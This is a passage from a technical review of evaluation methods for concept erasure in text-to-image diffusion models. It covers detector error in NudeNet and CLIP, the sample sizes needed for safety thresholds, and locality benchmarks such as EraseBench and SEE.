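| CLIP classifier | objects | the target is the closest match in a fixed list of labels |
| ResNet-50 | objects | the target is the top prediction |
| OWL-ViT | objects | some region of the image matches the object's name |
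| NudeNet | nudity | confidence in an exposed body part passes a cut-off |
| GIPHY Celebrity Detector | faces | the celebrity is the top prediction |
| Style classifier | artists | the artist is among the top predictions |
| Question-answering model | anything one can ask about | the model answers "yes" when asked whether the target is there |

These rules matter when an image is ambiguous or shows several things. A CLIP classifier that assigns one label per image can count only the horse or the castle in a picture of both. OWL-ViT can find both because it searches for each named object separately.

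Li and colleagues count an artist as present if the name is among their style classifier's ten most likely answers. This is a strict test of erasure, since an image can count as a failure even when the classifier ranks nine other artists higher. A classifier that picked ten out of 100 artists at random would still count the erased artist as present in 10 per cent of images.

A paper may also use several detectors. Li and colleagues used ResNet-50 to detect "church", "garbage truck", "parachute" and "tench", and asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question for five other objects. A difference between two of their erasure rates can therefore come partly from the detectors.

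### Why a falling CLIP score is weaker evidence

For artistic styles, evaluators often report a CLIP score instead of a detection rate. Xiong and colleagues gave each model prompts of the form "Image in the style of" followed by an artist's name, then averaged the similarity between prompt and image. For 100 erased artists, the base model scored 29.63, MACE 22.59, UCE 21.35 and Semantic Surgery 20.75.

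But completeness concerns how many images still show the target, which an average similarity cannot show. Suppose an image with the artist's style scores 29 and one without it scores 19. An average of 21 could mean that every image keeps a faint trace of the style, or that 20 per cent of the images imitate it as well as before.

The score can also fall because the images have become worse in general. UCE's score fell by 12.17 on ordinary captions that name no artist, from 31.34 to 19.17, but by only 8.28 on the erased artists, so its low score on those artists may have little to do with style. ESD-u, a variant of ESD, had the lowest score on the erased artists, 19.66, but it scored 19.55 on 100 artists whose styles it was supposed to keep.

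A detection rate has errors too, but it estimates the right quantity. An evaluator can compare it with $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ and can correct it if the detector's error rates are known.

### NudeNet and the meaning of nudity

NudeNet gives each exposed body part it finds a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Evaluators decide which labels count as nudity and how high the confidence must be, and their choices differ. The cut-off is 0.45 for Li and colleagues, 0.6 in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) and 0.7 in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026). *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, citing NudeNet's high false-positive rate at lower cut-offs.

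The choice of labels varies just as much. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts nine labels, including feet, armpits and belly, so a fully dressed woman in sandals can count as nude. The Fisher-weighted paper counts only female breasts, male and female genitalia, and the anus. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) also counts four labels, but leaves out the anus and includes male breasts, so a shirtless man counts as nude.

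NudeNet flags some images that are not explicit under any of these lists. *VisualErase* (2026) reports false positives from covered people, suits of armour, puppets and blurred patches that resemble censorship. *TEA* (2026) compares NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that rates images against a safety policy. On the same images, which the unerased generator FLUX.1-dev produced from adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90 per cent and LlavaGuard 11.50 per cent. Part of this gap comes from different definitions, because LlavaGuard does not treat bare skin on a clothed person as unsafe in itself. An evaluator cannot tell which figure is more accurate without first deciding what counts as nudity.

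*VisualErase* combines the two detectors in a rule that uses LlavaGuard's answers to two questions and NudeNet's confidence. On 83 human-labelled images, the rule raised no false alarms on the 64 non-explicit images, a clear improvement, but it missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones (21 per cent). With only 64 non-explicit images, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent. The rule will probably do somewhat worse on new images, because the same 83 labels were used to choose its cut-offs.

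### Correcting for detector error

Let $p$ be the true share of images that show the target. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of those images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other images that it flags by mistake. The rate that the evaluator observes is then

$$r=\text{TPR}\times p+\text{FPR}\times(1-p)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

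$$p=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Wang and colleagues tested their CLIP classifier on 500 labelled images, 100 for each of five targets, and found a true positive rate of 97.0 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.55 per cent. If this classifier flags 2 per cent of an erased model's images, the share that actually contain the target is about $(0.02-0.0055)/(0.970-0.0055)$, or 1.5 per cent.

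If $p=0$, the observed rate is still 0.55 per cent on average, so a model that never draws the target would usually fail a threshold of 0.5 per cent on a large test. Raw counts from this detector therefore cannot confirm that a model meets any threshold below the detector's false-positive rate.

Subtracting the expected false positives helps only if the evaluator knows their rate precisely. The 0.55 per cent estimate comes from 11 false positives in 2,000 judgements, which is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. The error rates also differ between targets, so an observed rate of 2 per cent implies a true rate of about 0.8 per cent for "horse" (TPR 99 per cent, FPR 1.25 per cent) but 1.9 per cent for "dog" (TPR 90 per cent, FPR 0.25 per cent).

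A bigger problem is that these error rates were measured on the base model's images. To measure false positives for "horse", Wang and colleagues used pictures of dogs, cats, bears and castles. An erased model prompted for a horse may produce a donkey or a distorted four-legged animal, which is much easier to mistake for a horse.

Classifier error can differ across erasure methods even when the same classifier is used for all of them, because the methods produce different images. Wang and colleagues argue that the error does not differ, since the classifier is the same. But suppose the classifier labels 10 per cent of donkeys as horses. It would report horses in 10 per cent of the images from a method that replaces every horse with a donkey, and in almost none from a method that leaves an empty field, although both methods have removed every horse.

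The most direct solution is for people to label a sample of the erased model's images. When erasure is strong, the detector flags few images, so people can check them all and discard the false positives. They also need to check a random sample of the unflagged images to estimate how many targets the detector missed.

### How many images a threshold requires

Even a perfect detector leaves uncertainty, because the evaluator sees only some of the images that the model could produce. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no target in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. With one-sided 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator rules out every rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The highest rate that remains possible is

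$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Images, none showing the target | Highest true rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that produces no detections in 50 images might still draw the target almost 6 per cent of the time. To confirm that the rate is below 1 per cent, an evaluator needs about 300 images if the target never appears, 475 if it appears once, and 630 if it appears twice.

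Many published tests are smaller than this. Wang and colleagues used 100 direct images per target, which could at best confirm a threshold of 3 per cent. Xiong and colleagues' object results for paraphrased prompts come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests 50 images per class. If so, the 0 per cent that their method and Receler both scored for "cat" is compatible with true rates of up to 5.8 per cent.

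Detector error makes a zero-detection test even harder to pass. With a false-positive rate of 0.55 per cent, the chance that 299 target-free images produce no flags is about 19 per cent. An evaluator who required zero flags would therefore fail a model that had perfectly erased the concept about four times out of five, which is another reason to check flagged images by hand.

The formula also assumes independent images. The human check in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* covered 2,000 images per method, but these came from only 100 prompts. If some prompts nearly always produce the erased concept and the rest almost never do, 20 images from one prompt say little more than one image would about how common the bad prompts are. In the extreme case, 2,000 clean images are no better than 100, and rule out only a share of bad prompts above 3 per cent. Using many prompts with one image each avoids this problem,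 but it cannot show that any single prompt meets the threshold. Confirming a rate below 1 per cent separately for every I2P prompt would take about 1.4 million images.

### The I2P test of Semantic Surgery

Xiong and colleagues tested nudity erasure on all 4,703 I2P prompts. They erased "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic" together and scored the images with NudeNet at a cut-off of 0.6. The base model produced 751 detections. Semantic Surgery produced 47 when it only edited the prompt's embedding. It produced 1 when it also used visual feedback, an optional step that generates the image again if a detector finds the target in the first one.

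Each total is a sum of detections over eight body-part categories, and one image can produce several detections, although the paper describes the totals as numbers of images. Of the base model's 751 detections, 387 are armpits, bellies and feet. If we count only female breasts and genitalia, as one might under a stricter definition of nudity, the comparison between methods changes considerably.

| Method | All eight categories | Female breasts and all genitalia |
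|---|---|---|
| Base model | 751 | 293 |
| UCE | 165 | 34 |
| SLD | 149 | 72 |
| MACE | 123 | 33 |
| SAFREE | 82 | 20 |
| ESD-u | 55 | 20 |
| Semantic Surgery with feedback | 1 | 0 |

SLD does better than UCE on the total but has more than twice as many detections in the stricter count. MACE's lead over UCE and ESD-u's lead over SAFREE almost disappear. (The table leaves out Receler because its printed total is 159 but its categories add up to 120.)

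The total number of detections can fall while detections of explicit content rise. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports I2P counts for a different kind of generator, which builds an image at successively finer scales. Applying UCE to it lowered the total from 1,042 to 646, mainly because armpit detections fell from 485 to 104. Detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and detections of female genitalia rose from 2 to 13.

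The fall from 47 detections to 1 has another weakness as evidence, because NudeNet both triggers the feedback and scores the final images. If NudeNet misses nudity in the first image, the system doesn't generate a second one, and NudeNet will miss the same nudity again when it scores the result.

For example, suppose that 100 first images show nudity, NudeNet finds 80 of them, and every second generation is clean. The score is then zero, although 20 nude images remain. The usual correction for detector error cannot add these 20 back to the count, because the feedback has removed every image that NudeNet could detect. The feedback probably does remove much real nudity, but a count of 1 shows mainly that NudeNet detects almost none in the final images.

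The figure of 47 does not have this problem, so it is the fairer one to compare with other methods, none of which had a NudeNet loop. ESD-u had 55 detections, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8 between counts of this size, even if each detection came from a separate image. A fair test of the full system would give ESD-u the same feedback loop or score every method with a detector other than NudeNet.

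In their object test, Xiong and colleagues used separate detectors, with AOD triggering the feedback and OWL-ViT scoring the result. For direct prompts, feedback lowered the average rate at which the target appeared from 4.0 to 1.5 per cent. This is a reduction of 62 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for nudity, where the same detector did both jobs. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the shared detector, but the object result is better evidence that feedback works. AOD sometimes mistook a truck for an automobile and triggered an unnecessary second erasure, which Xiong and colleagues give as the main reason for a small loss of locality. Separate detectors can still share a weakness, such as missing small or partly hidden objects, so human checks remain useful.

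### A benchmark for nudity, violence and horror

Chen and colleagues compared 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 across three kinds of "not safe for work" (NSFW) content: nudity, violence and horror. They used I2P, the 4chan and template prompts, and 404 further prompts from Lexica. The base model generated 8,015 images from these prompts. Three experts labelled every image by majority vote.

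The researchers then used human labels to choose a detector. NudeNet agreed with the experts on nudity for 81.80 per cent of images. But always answering "no nudity" would be right for 84 per cent of the full collection, because only 16.04 per cent of it shows nudity. This comparison is rough, since the published scores for horror imply that the detector test had a different mix of images. Chen and colleagues instead chose a visual question-answering model, which covers all three themes and needs only a written question.

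Their main measure is the erasure proportion, the relative fall in the number of flagged images:

$$\text{EP}=\frac{N_{\text{origin}}-N}{N_{\text{origin}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{origin}}$ is the number of flagged images from the base model and $N$ is the number from the erased model. When each method had to erase all three themes at once, methods that act during generation did best. SLD at its strongest setting reached 91.81 per cent, and a negative prompt, which steers generation away from listed words, reached 71.65 per cent. The best fine-tuning method, AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, reached 70.58 per cent. MACE reached 33.51 per cent and ESD-u 5.44 per cent.

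These rankings depend heavily on the set-up. ESD-u had to erase 14 keywords together, from "nudity" to "exposed bone". When Chen and colleagues gave it the single keyword "nudity" and counted only nudity, it reached 72.11 per cent on I2P. Its poor overall score is therefore evidence about erasing many concepts with one setting, not about the method in general. Horror was the hardest theme for fine-tuning methods. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because horror depends more on mood and symbolism than on particular objects.

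They also address the problem of counting feet and armpits. Their genital ratio difference is the erasure proportion for breasts, buttocks and genitalia minus the proportion for other body parts. A positive value means a method removes explicit parts more thoroughly than harmless ones. SLD at its medium setting had the highest value, 12.03 points, while SalUn, which retrains the weights most sensitive to unsafe images, had −6.38. Across the benchmark, stronger erasure often came with worse image quality.

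The erasure proportion cannot be compared directly with a safety threshold, because it does not account for how often the target appeared before erasure. With four nudity keywords, ESD-u reached an erasure proportion of 64.00 per cent on I2P and 80.86 per cent on the template prompts. The experts had found nudity in 15.52 per cent of the base model's I2P images and 27.33 per cent of its template images. If the reductions hold for human labels too, about 5.6 per cent of the I2P images and 5.2 per cent of the template images still show nudity, despite the large difference in erasure proportion.

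The benchmark's figures also show that detector error can change after erasure. For horror, the question-answering model had an accuracy of 89.25 per cent, a recall (TPR) of 94.75 per cent and an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of 83.75 per cent. These imply a false-positive rate of about 13 per cent. The experts found horror in 20.67 per cent of the I2P images, so the detector should have flagged about 30 per cent of the base model's images. If it still flagged 13 per cent after a perfect erasure, the largest possible reduction in flagged images would be about 57 per cent. Yet SLD at its strongest setting achieved a reduction of 82.19 per cent. The false-positive rate must have been far lower on its images, perhaps because they were less gloomy overall. Correcting SLD's result with the base model's error rates would therefore give a negative estimate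 of the share of images containing horror.

### How researchers choose the threshold

A safety threshold should depend on the harm a failure would cause, since a sexual image of a real person can do serious damage and an unwanted garbage truck is only a nuisance. None of the main studies derives a threshold from harm. Xiong and colleagues call $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ a target performance level, but they set no value for it in their definition or main experiments, which compare methods with one another. Wang and colleagues single out methods that suppress the target in more than 90 per cent of direct-prompt images, but they do this to describe a trade-off and don't claim that a 10 per cent failure rate is safe. Chen and colleagues rank methods into three levels, with the best three at the top and the worst three at the bottom, so some method always reaches the top level, however often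 it fails.

A threshold based on harm would have to account for how many images people generate. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a user who makes 100 images from a prompt has a 63 per cent chance of getting the target at least once. A service that receives a million such requests a day would produce about 10,000 images of the target. If its operator could accept only ten a day, the threshold would have to be 0.001 per cent. Confirming that rate takes about 300,000 images, none of which shows the target, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.55 per cent would wrongly flag about 1,650 of them.

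## Measuring locality: unrelated concepts, neighbours and image quality

Locality concerns everything the model can draw other than the erased concept, so evaluators have to choose what to check. Some measure general image quality on everyday captions, usually from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Others count how often the edited model still draws unrelated concepts, such as a house after "cat" is erased, or neighbour concepts, such as a lynx. Papers report all of these measures as locality, specificity or preservation, although a model can maintain its image quality and still draw houses but no longer be able to draw a lynx.

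### How FID, CLIP score and CMMD work

To compute FID, an evaluator passes two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. The evaluator then takes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in each set and combines them:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

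Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average image changes. The second grows when the images vary in a different way, for instance when the erased model draws every dog in the same pose. FID does not detect differences that leave both the mean and the covariance unchanged. It also needs many images, because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate.

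The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its caption. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and the score is the cosine similarity of their two vectors, usually multiplied by 100 and averaged over captions. A model could keep its score after erasure while generating quite different images from those it generated before.

CMMD compares two sets of images, as FID does, but uses CLIP's image vectors and does not reduce each set to a mean and a covariance:

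$$\mathrm{CMMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The function $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms are the average similarity between images within each set ($x$ and $x'$ from one, $y$ and $y'$ from the other), and the last term subtracts the average similarity between images from different sets. If both sets follow the same distribution, the terms cancel and CMMD is zero. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* uses CMMD because it agrees with human judgement better than FID does and gives more stable estimates.

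None of these numbers is a probability, so an evaluator cannot compare any of them with the tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$.

### What FID shows after the erasure of 100 styles

Xiong and colleagues computed FID on 30,000 MS-COCO captions for methods that had each erased 100 artists' styles. The base model scored 14.04, UCE 77.72 and MACE 12.71. Because the base model's score is not zero, FID must here compare each model's images with real photographs rather than with the base model's images. It therefore doesn't measure locality, which concerns how far a model's images have moved from the base model's.

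The gap between 14.04 and 77.72 is still good evidence of damage. The square root of FID satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between UCE's images and the base model's is at least the difference between their distances from the photographs. This difference is $\sqrt{77.72}-\sqrt{14.04}\approx 5.07$, and squaring it gives an FID of at least 25.7 between the two sets of images. These captions name no artist, so a change of this size is damage to general image generation.

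The same calculation gives only a wide range for MACE. Its distance from the base model could be anywhere between $\sqrt{14.04}-\sqrt{12.71}$ and $\sqrt{14.04}+\sqrt{12.71}$, or an FID between 0.03 and 53.5. Its images could be nearly the same as the base model's, or they could differ a great deal and happen to lie slightly closer to the photographs. MACE's CLIP score on the same captions fell from 31.34 to 29.51, so its images fit their captions less well than before, and its FID of 12.71 is not evidence of better preservation.

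Semantic Surgery's results raise the same problem. After the style erasure, it matched the base model exactly, with an FID of 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.34, as expected of a method that leaves a prompt alone when it detects no target. After it erased nudity, its FID was 12.2 and its CLIP score 30.75. Xiong and colleagues describe the lower FID as an improvement in image quality, which it may be. But if the two runs differed only in the erasure, the method must also have altered images for some everyday captions, which counts as a change under the locality criterion.

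One way to measure locality is to compare the erased model directly with the base model. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* gives both models the same 5,000 MS-COCO captions and computes CMMD between the two sets of pictures. A score of zero means that the erasure caused no measurable change.

### How an average hides a lost neighbour

Even with the right reference, everyday captions rarely mention any particular neighbour. Suppose 30 of 30,000 captions mention a donkey, and erasing "horse" ruins every donkey, lowering the CLIP score on those captions from 31 to 25. The average over all captions falls by only 0.006, which may not show in a table with two decimal places. FID and CMMD also dilute the loss, because the other 29,970 images have not changed.

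Tests on unrelated concepts can completely miss damage to neighbouring ones. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used Receler to erase "cat". The proportion of images in which a CLIP classifier recognised the intended animal fell from 94 to 12 per cent for lynx, from 100 to 27 per cent for tiger and from 84 to 15 per cent for panther. Recognition of houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100 per cent with every method they tested, so those two concepts could not help anyone choose between the methods.

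Averaging over only nine concepts can also dilute the damage to one of them. Xiong and colleagues measured locality as average accuracy on the nine other classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten object types. When they erased "automobile", the average was 79.78 per cent, 7.78 points below the base model's 87.56 per cent. They trace much of their method's loss of locality to confusion between trucks and automobiles. If trucks accounted for the whole fall in this case, accuracy on trucks would have dropped by about 70 points.

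### Why the base model is the right reference

The base model does not always generate what a prompt describes, so an erasure method's locality score should be compared with the base model's score. On the CIFAR-10 test, the base model averaged 87.33 per cent. Semantic Surgery scored 85.56 per cent, a loss of less than two points, and MACE scored 79.09 per cent, a loss of about eight.

The tolerance has to apply to the change from the base model, as it does in the formal definition, because raw scores can misidentify which concept was damaged more. When Receler erased "goat", the share of images in which the classifier recognised a bighorn sheep fell from 99 to 56 per cent, while the share for the ibex fell only from 46 to 45 per cent. The scores after erasure, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that the ibex was damaged more, because its score is lower.

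When the base model's score for a concept is low, the concept can vanish without the drop exceeding the tolerance. An evaluator can leave such concepts out, or report the share of the original score that remains alongside the drop in points. When AdvUnlearn erased "goat", ibex recognition fell from 46 to 14 per cent, a drop of 32 points that left about 30 per cent of the original score.

Classifier errors can also cause a low score. The base model scored 37 per cent for "goat" but 98 per cent for "Nubian goat". Stable Diffusion is unlikely to draw one breed so much better than goats in general. If both names were among the labels, the classifier may have labelled many ordinary goats as Nubian.

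Chance matters more here than in a test of completeness, because both rates are estimates. If a concept appears about 90 per cent of the time and an evaluator makes 100 images with each model, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Confirming that the difference is within 5 points takes roughly 280 images from each model, even if the observed rates are identical.

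### Comparing images or comparing frequencies

An evaluator can give the base model and the erased model the same prompt and random seed, then compare the two pictures. A common measure is LPIPS, which runs both pictures through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. Gandikota and colleagues used it to evaluate ESD. This comparison is sensitive to small damage, such as an extra leg, but it also penalises harmless changes. If the base model draws a donkey facing left in a field and the erased model draws an equally good donkey facing right on a road, the LPIPS difference will be large, even though both pictures serve a user who asked for a donkey equally well.

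The alternative, which the locality condition describes, is to count how often the donkey appears with each model. This ignores the donkey's pose, but it penalises improvements because the condition limits rises as well as falls. When UCE erased "seal" in the tests by Amara and colleagues, recognition of walruses rose from 77 to 87 per cent. This exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, although someone who asks for a walrus would be pleased with it. On prompts that name the concept being measured, limiting only falls makes more sense. On other prompts, a rise can still be damage, for example if walruses start to appear in pictures of beaches.

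Counting also penalises any change that causes a detection error, such as a donkey that is now smaller or partly behind a fence. And it misses distortion that leaves the donkey recognisable.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by keeping the seeds the same, running the detector on each pair of pictures, and reporting separately how many donkeys disappeared and how many appeared. If ten of 100 seeds lose their donkey and ten others gain one, the frequency stays the same, but the separate counts show that the erasure affected a fifth of the pictures. An image-quality score on the pairs that kept their donkey would detect the distortions.

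### EraseBench: paraphrases and similar concepts

EraseBench, the benchmark by Amara and colleagues, contains more than 100 concepts. Each target has a set of paraphrases, which should disappear with it, and a set of similar concepts, which should survive. The targets fall into four groups:

- **Similar objects.** For "cat", the paraphrases include "kitten" and "tabby", and the similar concepts include the tiger, lynx and panther.
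- **Similar artists.** For Monet, the similar artists are Pissarro and Sisley. The paraphrases describe the target's style without the artist's name.
- **Subset and superset.** The pairs in this group are mostly members of one wider category, such as goldfish and guppy.
- **Pairs that go together.** Examples are lock and key, or sun and moon.

The researchers erased each target from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. They used more than ten prompts per concept, from "a cat" to long scene descriptions, and generated ten images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images in which the CLIP classifier found the requested concept. The target and paraphrase columns refer to the similar-objects group.

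| Method | Target | Paraphrases | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE preserved neighbours best in all three groups shown, but it left the target in 41.8 per cent of images, so part of its locality comes from weak erasure. The other methods lost about 20 points on similar objects. Losses on artists were larger, at 46 points for Receler and 42 for AdvUnlearn. In the subset-superset group, the base model drew the similar concepts recognisably in 92.1 per cent of images, compared with 66.9 per cent for MACE, 60.1 for AdvUnlearn and 36.7 for Receler.

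Losses for some individual concepts are much larger than the averages. UCE's average on similar objects fell by only 2.3 points, less than the uncertainty in the figures, but when it erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99 to 37 per cent. When AdvUnlearn erased "ukulele", recognition of violins fell from 100 to 43 per cent.

One result gives reason for caution about the classifier. It found seals in 53 per cent of images before erasure, but in 67 to 74 per cent after ESD, UCE and MACE had erased "seal". Erasure could have made the pictures more typical of a seal, but competition between labels may also have affected the classifier's results, as it probably did with "goat" and "Nubian goat".

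Amara and colleagues checked the classifier's results with Gecko, a method in which a language model writes questions about a prompt and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. They applied it to 6,246 images for four targets. On prompts without the target, the average score fell from 77.6 for the base model to 74.3 for UCE, 68.6 for AdvUnlearn and 67.9 for MACE.

They also used a model trained on human ratings to score visible distortions, where a higher score means fewer distortions. After "cat" was erased, the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4 for UCE, 73.5 for MACE and 74.6 for AdvUnlearn. UCE did best at keeping neighbours recognisable across the benchmark, but it distorted pictures of these related concepts at least as much as the other methods did. Separately, 11 people from the researchers' institution each judged 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that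 UCE was meant to preserve. They preferred the quality of the base model's pictures and found fewer distortions in them. The sample was small, but the result supports measuring quality as well as recognition.

### SEE: damage to neighbours and evasion

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) from a hierarchy of concepts. It has 79 objects from MS-COCO in 11 superclasses such as "vehicle" and "food". A prompt can specify an object's size, colour and material, each with three options, or omit any of them. This gives $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. With four images per prompt, each model produces 20,224 images.

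The hierarchy determines which concepts a method should erase and which it should preserve. If the target is "car", the erase set contains "car" and all its variants, such as "red car", and the preserve set contains everything else. The researchers tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including SPM, which attaches small trained adapters to the model. They repeated some tests on two later versions and got similar results. CLIP and three question-answering models served as detectors and mostly agreed to within a few points. The table gives the CLIP results as percentages.

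| Method | Target found, erase set | Concept found, preserve set | Target's attribute found on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Saha and colleagues found that erasure did the most damage to concepts close to the target, whether they measured closeness by the similarity of CLIP embeddings or by the number of changes needed to turn one prompt into the other. Before erasure, CLIP detected wine glasses in 91 per cent of the images that should have shown them. For four of the methods, erasing "cup" reduced this to between 41 and 47 per cent.

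Every method lost at least 25 points overall on the preserve set, which is surprising because most of that set is unrelated to any given target (for "cup" it includes giraffes and toilets). On EraseBench the houses and balloons were unharmed, and in the CIFAR-10 test by Xiong and colleagues UCE lost less than 2 points on the other classes. Part of the difference may come from attributes such as colour, which some SEE targets include. After erasing "green broccoli", the methods could no longer draw a green handbag. An edit that weakens the word "green" can damage every green object in the preserve set. Erasing an object without an attribute should therefore do less damage than the table suggests.

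The hierarchy also allows a test of evasion, which means recovering an erased concept by asking for a more specific version of it. Saha and colleagues erased each superclass and then requested its members. Erasing "vehicle" had little effect on prompts for cars, buses and the like. CLIP still found a vehicle in 91.6 to 95.4 per cent of the images, depending on the method, compared with 95.7 per cent for the base model. In seven of the 11 superclasses, every method left the rate above 80 per cent. Kitchen objects were among the superclasses where erasure worked best, but even there the rate fell only from 94.5 per cent to between 58.9 and 66.1 per cent.

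Whether a surviving car is a failure depends on what the developer meant by "vehicle". SEE counts it as a failure of completeness, but the formal locality condition requires the model to keep generating cars, just as it requires the model to keep generating Siamese cats after "cat" is erased. For safety targets such as nudity, SEE's reading is right.

Listing every variant as a target does not fully solve the problem. Models still generated couches after the methods targeted "couch" and its 63 variants all at once. Erasing the variants one after another worked considerably better, although models edited with RECE and MACE still generated objects that resembled couches.

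### Attribute leakage

When an object is erased, its attributes can move to another object in the image. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage and test it with prompts that name the target with an attribute and a second object without one, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". After one method erased "couch", the model drew two blue potted plants. In another example, with "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced wooden birds. In the model's cross-attention maps, which show where each word affects the picture, the influence of "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird, which may explain the result.

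The base model also misplaces attributes. It gave the second object the target's attribute in 35.0 per cent of images, so an evaluator should again count only the increase over that rate. The increase was smallest for UCE (17.1 points), which also did best on the preserve set, and largest for SPM (26.1 points).

Part of this increase may have causes other than damage to the second object. In the picture with two blue plants, one may have replaced the couch, in which case the model applied "blue" to the substitute. Size is even harder to judge. If the couch disappears from a picture of a large couch and a donut, the donut may fill the frame, and a detector will probably call it large. This could be one reason size produced the most leakage of the three kinds of attribute. A colour or a material is stronger evidence, since being alone in a picture does not make a bird look wooden. An evaluator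 could separate these effects by comparing the picture with the base model's picture of the second object alone.

### Who picks the neighbours

A neighbour score covers only a chosen list of concepts, and benchmark writers compile these lists in very different ways. Amara and colleagues gave a language model one worked example (for "cat") and asked it for four similar concepts and three paraphrases of each new target. People then checked that image generators could draw them. SEE includes every concept outside the erase set and sorts them by distance. Wang and colleagues chose concepts whose activations in the generator overlap with the target's.

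The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on these choices. EraseBench lists "kitten" as a paraphrase of "cat", while Wang and colleagues list it as a neighbour. When Receler erased "cat", recognition of kittens fell from 100 to 2 per cent. This drop counts as excellent erasure on EraseBench, but would count as severe damage to a neighbouring concept under Wang and colleagues' list.

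Some of EraseBench's neighbours contain the target, so a method that erases the target properly loses points. Models are supposed to keep pandas after losing "bear", sundaes after losing "ice cream" and, among the more sensitive concepts, strapless dresses after losing "bare shoulders". The conflict is milder for Van Gogh, whose paraphrase mentions Post-Impressionism, a movement that also includes Cézanne and Bernard, the two painters whose styles the model should preserve. The list also gives a violin as a neighbour of an emerald, presumably by mistake.

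The choice of neighbours can also reverse a ranking. Over all ten object targets, UCE kept neighbours recognisable in 82.7 per cent of images and AdvUnlearn in 64.3 per cent. But on the six neighbours of "cat" and "goat" for which Amara and colleagues report separate results, UCE averages 66.7 per cent and AdvUnlearn 74.5. Their Gecko test, which covered those two targets and two others, also puts AdvUnlearn ahead, with 83.1 per cent against 80.3 for UCE on questions about whether a similar object was present.

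Random selection avoids hand-picking but may miss the closest neighbours. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* uses 50 randomly drawn artists to measure how well other styles are preserved after erasing Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet or Pollock. All 50 have first names beginning with A, so they were evidently drawn from the start of an alphabetical list. They include photographers and the manga artist Akira Toriyama, but not Pissarro, Sisley or Cézanne. A method could therefore do well on this list and still erase Impressionism along with Monet.

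The paper keeps the neighbours hidden from the methods during erasure, a precaution that other evaluators should copy. Many methods accept a list of concepts to preserve. If a developer puts the benchmark's neighbours on that list, a good score shows that those neighbours survived, but it is weak evidence that unlisted neighbours would too.

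## Robustness to paraphrased and indirect prompts

A developer cannot list every concept to preserve or every way of asking for the target. Someone who wants an image of a dog from a model with "dog" erased can type the synonym "hound" or a description such as "a loyal pet with a wagging tail". Both are paraphrased prompts, because the user is still asking for a dog. An indirect prompt mentions only what usually surrounds the target, such as "a kennel at feeding time".

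If a model still draws a dog from a paraphrase of "dog" after that concept has been erased, the erasure has failed. If it draws a dog from an indirect prompt, such as one about a kennel, the erasure has failed only if the developer wanted no dogs in any picture. The same applies to a model that draws a horse from "a jockey at the racetrack" after horses have been erased.

### Why a description can bring back an erased word

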